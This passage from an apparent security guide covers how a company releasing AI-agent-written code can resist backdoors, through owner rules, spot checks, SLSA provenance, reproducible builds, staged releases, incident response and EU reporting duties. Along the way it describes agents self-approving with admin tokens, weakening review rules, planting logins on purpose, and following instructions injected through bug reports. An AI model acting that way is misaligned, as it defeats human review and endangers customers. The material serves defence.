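| Require a code owner's approval, and make every owner a person | A bot's approval satisfies the rule |
| Cancel approvals when anyone adds new code | A person approves at 17:00, an agent adds 50 lines at 02:00, and auto-merge accepts them |
| Let nobody bypass the rules, including administrators | An agent with an administrator's token merges its own work |
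| Keep the owners' credentials away from agents | An agent approves a change as if it were the owner |
| Don't count the author as a reader | The person who set the task approves it alone |
| Require two readers for the policy and the list of owners | An agent moves the login page into the unread row |

Cancelling old approvals is especially important with a tool like PR Steward, which keeps editing a pull request after people have commented on it. Spargo notes that a team can choose whether Claude Approvals counts the author as one of the required people. If the pull request comes from the agent's own account, GitHub won't list the person who set the task as its author, so the company has to record who that was in order to apply the rule about authors.

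Anthropic advises giving every file a human owner. Following this advice completely would stop all unread merges. The invoicing company could assign every file an owner, then exempt the few folders in its unread row. If an agent creates a folder that nobody anticipated, changes to it will then need a human reader by default.

GitHub accepts approval from either of the login page's two named owners, so a change can merge with only one reader. To require two, the company needs to add a required check, a small program that counts approvals from named people and ignores bots. The program's list of names has to be kept where agents can't edit it. Anthropic says automatic release gates likewise work only if the agent can't write to the records they read.

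Claude Approvals takes its policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request shouldn't be able to loosen the rules for its own merge. But if it merged, the looser rules would apply to every later change that night. Before relying on this, the company should open a harmless pull request that touches the login page, have only a bot approve it, and check that it doesn't merge.

### What spot checks can find

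The company could also have a person read some of the 32 unread changes, chosen at random. Suppose the sample is 10% and the reader recognises 60% of the backdoors in the changes they open. The chance of finding a particular backdoor is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, so it survives with a probability of 94%. Reading more helps, but the hours add up:

| Share of unread changes sampled | Reading time a night | Chance that one backdoor survives |
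|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 hours | 94% |
| 25% | 4 hours | 85% |
| 50% | 8 hours | 70% |
| 100% | 16 hours | 40% |

The 60% detection rate is generous, since it is about the best that instructed developers reached in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, where nobody had hidden the flaws. If reviewers caught 30% instead, a backdoor would go undetected 97% of the time when they read a 10% sample of changes.

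An attacker who keeps trying faces only slightly worse odds. If the reader has a 6% chance of finding each backdoor, the attacker would have to plant 12 before the reader was more likely than not to find at least one (1 − 0.94¹² is about 52%). The first 11 might already be on customers' machines. If the reader starts at 09:00, even a backdoor found that morning has been out for three hours, unless the company holds the sampled changes back from the release.

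Ranking changes by how unusual they look could help the reader find more backdoors. If half of all backdoors were in the most unusual-looking tenth of changes, reading that tenth would find 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% of them in the same 1.6 hours. How well such a ranking would work is a guess, and an attacker might learn to avoid it, so part of the sample should stay random.

Random checks are still worth doing to measure ordinary mistakes, and they may show that a human should read all changes to a particular folder, but they are only weak evidence that no backdoors got in.

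### What audit rules require

Auditors call the principle behind a second reader "separation of duties", meaning that nobody should be able to both make a change and approve it. The rules a software company is likely to face differ in how strictly they apply this principle to code, and most don't mention AI reviewers.

Business customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses its security controls. The SOC 2 criteria require a company to authorise, test and approve changes, but not to have a second person read the code. The company describes its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they are suitable and whether the company followed them. An AI approval could therefore be acceptable if the company describes it honestly and the auditor agrees. Practice seems unsettled. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the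 forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, someone planning to drop human approvers for certain kinds of change asks whether anybody has done so and how they worded the control.

The payment-card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. Version 4.0.1 requires a security review of custom software before release. If the company reviews code manually, the reviewer must know how to review code securely and must not be its author, and management must approve the result. An AI reviewer doesn't meet the requirements for a manual reviewer, but the standard doesn't require every review to be manual. These rules would apply to the invoicing company only if its product handled card payments.

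At its strictest level, the 2025 security baseline from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, requires open-source projects to get approval for changes from at least one human who isn't the author. Scorecard, the foundation's tool for rating projects, doesn't count reviews by bots, including AI ones. The top source level of SLSA, a framework for supply-chain security, also calls for two trusted people to agree to each change.

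Even Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, which promotes review by agents, keeps human review for regulated and critical code. The invoicing company should check its contracts as well as the standards. If it has promised customers that a second person reviews every change, merging 32 changes a night without human review breaks that promise, even if its auditor accepts the practice.

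## Proving that the released program came from the approved source

The invoicing company's checks approve source code, but its customers install a program built from that code. At 05:00 a build system translates the approved code into machine instructions, adds outside packages and settings, and packs everything into an installer that hardly anyone can read. If a backdoor gets in during the build, 3,000 customers will install it even when none of the night's 40 changes was malicious.

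### SolarWinds: a swapped source file

SolarWinds sold Orion, a set of network-management tools that many large American companies and much of the federal government used. Intruders first got into the company's development systems on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021), and soon began testing whether they could add their own code to Orion without anyone noticing.

The SolarWinds intruders left the source code in the company's repository alone and put a program on the build server. CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated, named its analysis *SUNSPOT* after that program. SecurityWeek reports that the program checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion and, if so, replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor. Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021) notes that the intruders also added safeguards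 against failed builds, which would have prompted the developers to investigate.

SolarWinds then signed the infected program with its own key and sent it out as a routine update in the spring of 2020. The signature was genuine, so customers' machines accepted it. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version, though the attackers seem to have gone on to target only a few hundred of them. The backdoor stayed hidden until December 2020, when the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to an Orion update.

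Someone who read every line in SolarWinds' repository would have found nothing wrong. Keeping the signing key secret wouldn't have helped either, because the company itself signed the bad file. But if SolarWinds had built the same source on an unconnected machine, the result should have differed from the file it signed.

### XZ Utils: a build step missing from the repository

XZ Utils is a small open-source package for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan started sending in useful patches in 2021 and, over more than two years, earned enough trust to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor.

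Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, inside compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions such as Debian download and build from. A person reading the repository would have seen some unreadable test files and nothing that used them. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, points out that in version 5.6.0 even the tests didn't use them.

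When a distribution built the package from the archive, the extra line unpacked the hidden code and added it to the compression library. Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers, so that it loaded this library indirectly, through another component. The backdoor could then interfere with how OpenSSH checked login keys.

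Andres Freund, a software engineer who stresses that he isn't a security researcher, noticed that logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from a tool that looks for memory faults. He first suspected that someone had broken into Debian, then traced the problem to the XZ release itself and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then, few distributions had shipped the affected versions, mostly in pre-release editions.

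This was lucky, since a tidier backdoor might not have slowed anything down. An overnight build could at least repeat Freund's accidental check by timing a login in the old and new versions before each release. A more direct defence is to build from the repository and ignore release archives. That can be laborious for outside packages, because somebody has to work out which state of the repository each release came from. Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested ways to do this on 2,984 Python packages, in work summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026). Going by version labels seemed to work for 85% of the packages, but the failures left over 10 million saved changes to audit. Matching the files' contents cut that number to under 65,000.

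### Thompson's compiler

A build also depends on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, argued that a compiler could hide a backdoor that appears in no source code at all:

1. Someone changes a compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the trick.
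2. They add a further rule. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both tricks into the copy.
3. They compile this version once, install it, and delete both tricks from the source.
4. The source of both programs is now clean. Every compiler that people build with the infected one still has the tricks, and so does every login program.

David A. Wheeler worked out a practical defense that uses an independent compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the independent one B. B compiles A's source into a working copy of A. The copy's machine code differs from A's because B translates differently, but the copy should follow the same rules as A. The copy then compiles A's source again. If A has not been tampered with, and always gives the same output for the same input, the result should match, bit for bit, what A produces when it compiles its own source. If A contains Thompson's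 tricks, the files will differ. B doesn't have to be trustworthy in every respect, as long as it doesn't contain the same tricks.

This risk is remote for the invoicing company as long as it uses a common compiler from the original publisher and someone has checked the compiler's fingerprint. The risk would grow if an agent could install a patched compiler to get a difficult build working, so agents shouldn't be able to change the compiler on the build machine.

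### What provenance records, and the SLSA levels

Provenance is a signed record of which source, build system and steps produced a released file. For the 06:00 release, it would contain the file's fingerprint, the fingerprint of the commit (a saved state of the source) it was built from, and the build service and instructions used. A program can compare the record with what the company expects.

How much the record is worth depends on who could have forged it. The SLSA framework (short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this. Its current version is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels for the build:

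| Level | What it requires | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Anything |
| Build L1 | A record of how the build ran | It exposes mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit | Anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | It exposes changes to the file after the build | Tampering during the build |
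| Build L3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing each other, and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build takes an exploit beyond most attackers | Bad source, bad build instructions, or a flaw in the service |

Version 1.2 also added the separate source levels. The lower levels cover a reliable history of changes, then rules that the system enforces continuously, and the highest covers the two-person approval mentioned earlier.

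An attack in May 2026 exploited the difference between L2 and L3. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for web applications, and one of its CI jobs ran code from strangers' pull requests with the project's own permissions. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes the attack. On 11 May an attacker used such a pull request to leave tampered files in a cache, much as an attacker could have done at Cline. The release job later loaded the files, and the tampered code took the job's identity token from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations.

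Every malicious TanStack file had valid provenance that named the right repository and release job. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had described the short-lived credentials behind this kind of publishing as impossible to steal or reuse. Their short lifetime didn't help, because the tampered code was already running inside the release job.

Some press reports said the packages had reached Build L3. The SLSA project disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance only reaches L2, while L3 requires a build service to prevent both the cache tampering and the access to signing secrets. The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but the published L3 requirements do rule out both. A buyer should ask which level the build service meets, because a valid signature doesn't establish that.

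On GitHub, a team can reach L3 by having its projects call a shared set of build instructions instead of using their own. Whoever controls the shared instructions controls every build, so the invoicing company should keep these instructions in a separate repository that its agents can't write to.

### A second builder

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical file. In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026) names timestamps as by far the most common obstacle, followed by the names of the folders where the build ran. The invoicing company can remove both by setting the build's clock to the time of the commit and always building in the same folder.

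It can then build every release twice, on systems that share no caches or administrators, and compare the fingerprints. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), which summarises their paper, Bastin and Galowicz already do this for DevGuard, an open-source security tool, building its images on GitHub and on German-hosted infrastructure. They argue that matching results are better evidence against tampering than provenance alone. The SolarWinds case supports them, because an accurate record of that build would have named the right repository and server even though the software had been tampered with.

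If the builds differ for harmless reasons once in 20 releases, the company will see about 18 mismatches a year, and after a few someone will probably set the release program to continue despite them. It is better to spend a week removing the causes first. Some tools instead ignore differences known to be harmless. They are useful for judging other people's packages, but the company should insist on identical files for its own product, because any difference a tool ignores could hide a backdoor.

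Muto and Suzaki, in another paper covered in the same summary, point out that a rebuild can reproduce a compromised build if it uses the wrong tools or inputs. For example, if both builders download the same infected compiler, their files will match even though both are compromised.

### One release, from commit to signature

When merging stops at 05:00, the merging program records the latest commit on the main version. The build service starts a fresh machine, fetches that commit, installs the packages listed in the lockfile from the company's mirror, disconnects from the network and builds. By 05:15 it has an installer and signed provenance, and the other builder, at a different hosting company, has done the same work.

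A small release program then checks that the provenance has a genuine signature from the expected service and names the recorded commit. It also compares the two fingerprints and confirms that both builds finished successfully. The last check matters because both TanStack runs that published malicious packages failed. A test had found a problem, but the files had already been published with the stolen token.

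If everything matches, the release program requests a signature for the installer from a signing service. The signing service keeps the key in hardware that can use it but can't reveal it, and accepts requests only from the release program. The company has already separated its credentials by job, and it should also separate building from signing, because the build steps run code that agents wrote. Customers' machines accept only installers with this signature.

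| Tampering | What exposes or stops it |
|---|---|
| An agent uploads an installer of its own | It has no release signature, so customers' machines refuse it |
| An intruder replaces the file on the download server | The signature no longer matches the file |
| Somebody starts a build from a branch that never merged | The provenance names the wrong commit |
| An intruder swaps a source file on one build machine, as at SolarWinds | The two fingerprints differ |
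| A release archive contains an extra build step, as in XZ Utils | Both builders start from the repository, so the step never runs |
| Another job leaves tampered files in a cache, as at TanStack | An L3 service prevents it, and the other builder doesn't share the cache |
| The mirror contains a malicious package | Nothing here, because both builders install it |
| An agent puts a hidden login in the approved source | Nothing here |

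GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) also recommends that the automatic job only stage a new version of an npm package, and that a person approve it before anyone can download it. At the invoicing company, this would delay every release until 09:00. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only when the night's work changes how the product is built.

### When the backdoor is in the approved source

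Suppose an agent changes the login page to accept any password for one customer number, and the change gets past the tests and the AI reviewer. Both builders compile it correctly and get the same file. The provenance lists the right commit, the release program finds nothing wrong, and the signing service signs the file. Customers can then verify that the program came from the company's approved source, but it still contains the backdoor.

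These checks can work as intended and still pass insecure code. Levsen says that insecure software remains insecure when people build it reproducibly, and SLSA excludes code quality from its scope. The SolarWinds intruders went to great trouble to attack the build server, but an attacker who can get a change merged unread has much less reason to do so. A company that releases unread code should still protect its build, but expect most of the remaining risk to come from the source.

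Provenance narrows the search for a backdoor. If the builds are sound, the backdoor has to be in the commit, an outside package or the build tools, and the company has a copy of all of them. SLSA's source levels can add a signed record of how each change was approved. For many of the invoicing company's changes, an accurate record would show that no person read them. Some customers may object to that, but they can find out before they install the update.

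### Which build files need a human owner

Build scripts and CI files are usually in the same repository as the product, so an agent can edit them in an ordinary pull request. Once the edit merges, it is part of the approved source. If an agent adds a step that copies something extra into the installer, both builders will run it and produce matching fingerprints. A reviewer who reads only the product's code won't see the addition.

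Cutting off the network during the build prevents a step like this from downloading anything, but it wouldn't have stopped the XZ backdoor, whose hidden code was already in the test files. If the build machine hadn't received the test files, the extra line would have had nothing to unpack.

The company's policy already requires two human readers for build and CI files, but it has to decide which files count:

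| Files | What a bad edit could do | Who may change them |
|---|---|---|
| CI files | Run a stranger's code with the project's rights, or give a job a credential it doesn't need | Agents propose, two people read |
| Build scripts and the list of files to pack | Add something to the installer that isn't in the product's source | Agents propose, two people read |
| The build machine's image, including the compiler | Alter the program that translates everything else | Agents propose, two people read |
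| Settings for where packages come from | Fetch packages from a stranger's server | Agents propose, two people read |
| The release program and its list of trusted builders | Accept a file that only one builder made | People only, in a separate repository |
| Test data | Store code for a later build step to unpack | Agents, provided the build machine never receives it |

Some files are easy to overlook because they mix harmless settings with commands. In a JavaScript project, for example, the file that lists the packages can also contain commands that run during the build. The company should treat any file that can start a command as a build script, whatever its name. Someone should also read the existing CI files once, since they may contain dangerous settings that predate the agents.

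Agents have ordinary reasons to edit these files, such as raising the version number or adding a screen to the installer. To spare the readers from checking trivial edits, the company can move values like the version number into a data file that can't run commands, and let agents edit that file freely.

Checks can cover what a build does as well as its instructions. A program can compare the files in tonight's installer with those in last night's, and hold the release if no task accounts for a new file. Muto and Suzaki describe a system that records which files a build opens, so that others can verify the build without repeating it. In such a record, the XZ build would have stood out because it opened test files while compiling the library.

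### How widely projects use these methods

Linux distributions have come furthest with reproducible builds. In May 2026, Levsen reported that independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next version and 95.6% in its current one. Debian's release team then went from encouraging reproducible packages to enforcing them. *Bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) explains that the team's software now keeps a package out of the next version if it is new and nobody can reproduce it, or if it was reproducible and no longer is. Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Security updates to the current version did worse, at 82.7%, which is unfortunate because people install those fastest. Only 15 source packages caused that shortfall, so the percentage could change quickly.

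Other projects vary a good deal:

| Project | Share that rebuilders could reproduce exactly |
|---|---|
| Nix, a package collection | Up to 93% in 2024 |
| IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps | 66.7% of apps in June 2026 |
| PyPI, popular releases | 15.4% or 19.1% of rebuilds, depending on the tool |

The PyPI figures come from Dietrich and colleagues' study of 12,180 releases, again as Reproducible Builds summarises it. They understate how many packages are probably fine, because many of the differences were harmless. After allowing for those, the researchers counted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source as equivalent.

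A build that was once reproducible may also stop being so over time. Another group tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, an app store for open-source software, had earlier confirmed as reproducible. They built 83%, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. The invoicing company should therefore archive the packages and the build image for every release its customers still use, or it may be unable to repeat the check later.

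*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026), a study of four large registries (npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems), found signed provenance records for the latest release of only 2.0–6.6% of packages. Between 14.7% and 42.4% had no valid link to their source code, so nobody could easily try to rebuild them. These figures cover all packages, including many that hardly anyone uses, and could be quite different for popular ones.

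Trusted publishing, which replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones tied to a particular CI job, has spread further. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used it and that more than 20% of the year's uploads went through it. It makes uploading safer, but it doesn't prove what is in the file. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* describes it as not ready for critical projects, partly because people with direct access to a package can still publish with an ordinary token.

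The invoicing company can demand provenance for its own installer today, but not for everything inside it. If the 259 packages from the earlier install command were typical, 5 to 17 would have provenance. A more practical rule follows Debian's ban on regressions. If a package's earlier versions had provenance and a new one doesn't, the mirror blocks the new version until someone finds out why. Where earlier versions had provenance, this would catch a thief who uploads directly with a stolen token, as happened to LiteLLM, but it would have let the TanStack packages through.

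## Releasing in stages and responding when a backdoor has shipped

Some backdoors will get past every pre-release check. The invoicing company can still limit how many customers install a bad version before anyone notices, and it can prepare to withdraw one.

### Stages, rollback and holds

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, then to more users in steps, so the company can stop early if something goes wrong. With automatic rollback, a program monitors figures such as the number of crashes and failed requests, and returns users to the previous version when a figure passes a set limit.

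Both work well against crashes. If a new version crashes on one machine in ten and 30 customers install it first, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The rollback program can respond to a crash without identifying its cause.

A dormant backdoor doesn't change any of those figures. Suppose an attacker wants to get into the systems of five of the 3,000 customers. The chance that any of the five are among the first 30 to get the new version is about 5%, and the attacker can wait until everyone has it. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed hidden for months, so a few days of staging would have made little difference.

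Reliability measures can also miss backdoors. *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) describes a two-engineer team whose agents write most of the code, though a person still makes each release. The team's main reliability measure is the number of problems severe enough to need another release the same day, which fell from about ten in August to one in September. This drop is good evidence about faults people run into quickly but, like a low revert rate, weak evidence about backdoors.

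Rolling back is also harder when the product runs on customers' own machines. A well-designed updater rejects older versions, because an attacker could otherwise make customers install one with a known flaw, so the company has to publish the old code under a new version number. If the bad version changed how the product stores invoices, the old code may not be able to read them, so the team should test rolling back before each release.

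The simplest measure is to hold the release until somebody is at work. Moving it from 06:00 to 09:30 delays new features by three and a half hours but gives an employee time to read the night's alerts first.

### How many customers a backdoor reaches

Suppose the company releases a backdoored version at 06:00. The company can send it to all 3,000 customers at once, or to 1% on the first day, 10% on the second and everyone on the third. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that every machine installs the version as soon as its stage opens. A customer-hour is one customer running the backdoored version for one hour.

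| Someone notices after | Everyone at 06:00 | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3,000 customers, 12,000 customer-hours | 30 customers, 120 customer-hours |
| 30 hours | 3,000 customers, 90,000 customer-hours | 300 customers, 2,520 customer-hours |
| 100 hours | 3,000 customers, 300,000 customer-hours | 3,000 customers, 163,920 customer-hours |

Releasing in stages cuts the number of affected customers by 99% if someone notices the backdoor within four hours, and by 90% if someone notices it at 30 hours. If no one notices it until 100 hours, staging doesn't reduce the number, though most customers will have had the backdoor for two days less than they would have without staging.

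If the version goes out on a Friday and the stages advance automatically, everyone has it by Sunday morning, when nobody is watching. If a person has to start each stage on a working day, the last stage starts on Tuesday. By 10:00 that day, the hundredth hour, the total is 21,360 customer-hours, compared with 163,920 if the stages advance automatically.

The table overstates the benefit of staging in one respect, because it assumes that the time until someone notices a backdoor doesn't depend on how many customers have the version. If customers are the ones who find backdoors, a smaller group will take longer to find one. Suppose it takes 12,000 customer-hours of use before somebody notices something odd. With a full release to all 3,000 customers, that takes four hours. With stages, only 7,920 customer-hours have passed by the end of the second day, so the discovery comes about 49 hours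 after release. By then all 3,000 customers have the version, so staging has gained nothing.

So the company has to use the early stages to look for problems itself. An employee who starts at 09:00 can read a quarter of the unread changes in four hours, while only 30 customers have them. Without stages, every customer would already have the changes by then.

Releasing every night complicates staging, since three versions are moving through the stages at once and each includes the previous night's changes. Stopping Monday's version means stopping Tuesday's and Wednesday's too. The company should use the same customers, preferably volunteers, as the first group every night, or each new version will carry Monday's backdoor to more machines. It also needs a faster route for urgent security fixes, with a person deciding when to use it.

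### Signs of a live backdoor

A backdoor is easiest to notice when someone uses it, so the company can run a few installations of its own, filled with invented invoices, and record everything those installations do.

New outbound connections are the clearest sign of a backdoor. The sandbox comparison before merging can miss a connection that starts only days later, so the company should keep watching for new addresses on these installations. Customers can help if the company publishes the list of addresses the product needs, because their firewalls can then block and report anything else. But watching for new addresses won't catch a backdoor that waits for someone to connect from outside, or one that sends data through an approved address.

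Unexpected logins can reveal a backdoor that waits for an attacker to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy installation except the company's testers, so any other successful login warrants immediate investigation. On real installations, the product can show each customer's administrator when and from where people logged in. An administrator may recognise a login at 03:00 as a break-in, while to the company it would look like any of thousands of ordinary events.

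The company can also compare the program's behavior with its specification. An invoicing program has no obvious need to start a command window or open files outside its own folders. Moving the clock on a test installation two months ahead may trigger a backdoor that activates on a certain date, but it won't trigger one that activates on a particular customer number.

### What to do first

Suppose a decoy installation records a login that no employee made, at noon on Tuesday, 30 hours after Monday's release. The company finds that the login page accepts any password for one customer number. It should then act in this order:

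1. Stop the agents. One of them might pick up the fault as an ordinary bug and overwrite the evidence while fixing it. The company normally destroys each sandbox when its task ends, so it should first save a copy of any that are still running.
2. Freeze merges and releases, including the later stages of versions already on their way. This protects the other 2,700 customers, who would have received Monday's version on Wednesday morning.
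3. Copy the logs and the agents' transcripts, the records of what each agent read, wrote and ran, to a place that no agent or pipeline credential can reach. Some services delete old logs automatically.
4. Revoke every credential that the agents and the pipeline could use, then try the old ones to confirm that they fail. Cline deleted the wrong token and believed it had finished.
5. Rebuild from a version that predates the backdoor, on a fresh machine with new credentials, and release it under a new number.
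6. Re-examine everything that the same agent, model, tool or dependency touched.

If an attacker is publishing releases, revoking the release credential has to come first. Otherwise, it is worth taking a few minutes to copy the logs first, since they may show which credentials the attacker had.

The "known to be good" standard in step 5 is hard to meet. Sunday's version doesn't contain the login change, but it may contain whatever led to it, such as a poisoned package from the week before. The company may have to go back several versions and lose some working features. It should also tell affected customers early, because installing the clean version doesn't remove anything an intruder has left on their machines.

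### Why undoing one change isn't enough

Reverting the change to the login page would close only that login. If the agent was following instructions in a customer's bug report, the report is still in the queue and another agent may follow them tonight. If the instructions came from an altered settings file, they may have influenced every task since then. Later changes may also contain copies of the faulty function, and an intruder who used the login could have taken something that gives them another way in.

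The search can quickly become too large. Suppose the company adopted its current model 30 nights ago, and the model has since written 1,200 changes, or 240,000 lines, which would take 600 hours to read. Good records can narrow down where to start. They might show that the agent read the same bug report in three tasks and installed the same package in 11 others, and people can read those 14 changes in seven hours. If they find nothing else, the company can move on to the model's other changes to logins, permissions and network calls.

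An agent can help with the search, but like an AI reviewer, it shouldn't run on the same model as the suspect agent, because it may have the same blind spots. It also needs different tools, because a tampered plugin could hide files from both agents or take over the investigator as it took over the original.

The transcripts are also dangerous for the investigating agent to read, because they contain whatever text misled the first agent. The investigator should therefore work on a read-only copy, with no credentials and no network access beyond its model provider. A person should then check its conclusion against the logs.

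### Records to keep before anything happens

Provenance connects the released file to a commit, but it doesn't explain how an agent came to write that commit. For each change, the company needs to have kept:

| Record | What it lets the company find later |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, not just the product name | Every change by a model that turns out to be faulty |
| The task, the full prompt and the instruction files in force | Whether somebody asked for the change |
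| Every outside text the agent read, and who wrote it | Other tasks that read the same planted text |
| The tools and plugins, with their fingerprints | Everything a tampered tool touched |
| The packages installed, including for tests | Tasks that ran a malicious package the product never included |
| The commands run and the identity used | What an intruder could have reached |
| The checks, their results and any human approval | Which check failed to notice, and whether anyone read the change |

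Each commit should carry an identifier that leads to its record. The company should check that the identifier is still there after the merge, because merging can erase it.

Storing the records is cheap. If each one takes two megabytes, 40 changes a night come to about 29 gigabytes a year. Privacy is harder to protect, because bug reports can include customers' names and figures, so few people should have access to the records. A good test is to pick a random line from last month's release and time how long it takes to find the model, prompt and packages behind it. If that takes a day, the company will struggle to trace 1,200 changes.

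### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that these duties also cover products already on sale.

The manufacturer has to report. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, defines the manufacturer as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, so the invoicing company is the manufacturer if it sells in the EU, wherever its offices are.

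Two kinds of event trigger a report. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, including one that has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on users' systems.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
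|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

If an outsider used a bug report to plant a login and the company shipped it, the company almost certainly has to report a severe incident, even without evidence that anyone has used the login. The Act's own example of such an incident is an attacker getting malicious code into the channel for security updates. If an agent forgot to remove a test login and a researcher found it in good faith, the company probably doesn't have to report it until somebody misuses it.

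The reporting duty is less clear if an agent planted the login on purpose with no outsider involved. In the early warning for a severe incident, the company must state whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts. This suggests that incidents with other causes count too, so reporting seems the safer choice.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, the European Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. An unread alert at 02:10 probably doesn't meet that test. But if a monitoring agent investigates the alert and concludes at 02:15 that the product has a backdoor, a regulator could argue that the company knew at that point. The company can avoid this argument by counting from the agent's conclusion. It should also record when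 each person learned what, because the official platform, according to the guide, opened without a way to record the moment of awareness.

In the Tuesday example, if the company confirms the backdoor by 13:00, the early warning is due by 13:00 on Wednesday and the fuller notification by 13:00 on Friday. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance from the Irish cyber security agency, advises against delaying the early warning for a deep technical analysis. Under the same guidance, if the backdoor arrived in someone else's package, the company has to report once it confirms that its own product is affected.

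Reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to the national response team in the country where the company makes most of its product-security decisions. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, explains that the platform launched without a way for programs to submit reports. Each person who submits a report needs a personal EU account with a second login step. A company that automates everything else therefore still needs someone who can log in, including on weekends, and a colleague who can fill in for them.

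The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but can be fined for missing the later ones. Other laws, including the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law), may require separate reports. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, warns that the reporting thresholds and recipients differ between laws.

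### Who answers for code that no person read

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company that sells a product is responsible for it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes the same approach to compensation, and it covers software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a claimant has to show that a defect caused damage, but not that anybody was careless. The company is liable even if an agent wrote the code, and a hacker's use of a flaw doesn't reduce that liability.

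However, the directive would help few of the invoicing company's customers. Only individuals can claim under it, and they can claim for lost or corrupted data only if they didn't use the data professionally. A business whose invoices leaked would usually have to rely on its contract with the company. The maker of a family budgeting app would face more risk under the directive.

The company might want to pass the cost on to the supplier of its coding agent. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the maker of a defective component is liable as well as the maker of the product. A malicious commercial package inside the installer would fit that description. A coding agent that wrote part of the program but isn't included in it fits less well, so any claim against its supplier would probably depend on the company's contract with that supplier.

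Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises businesses to preserve evidence about safety and decisions, because courts can order a defendant to disclose it once a claim looks plausible. The invoicing company's records might show that nobody read the login change, but withholding them could be worse than disclosing them, since a court may then presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
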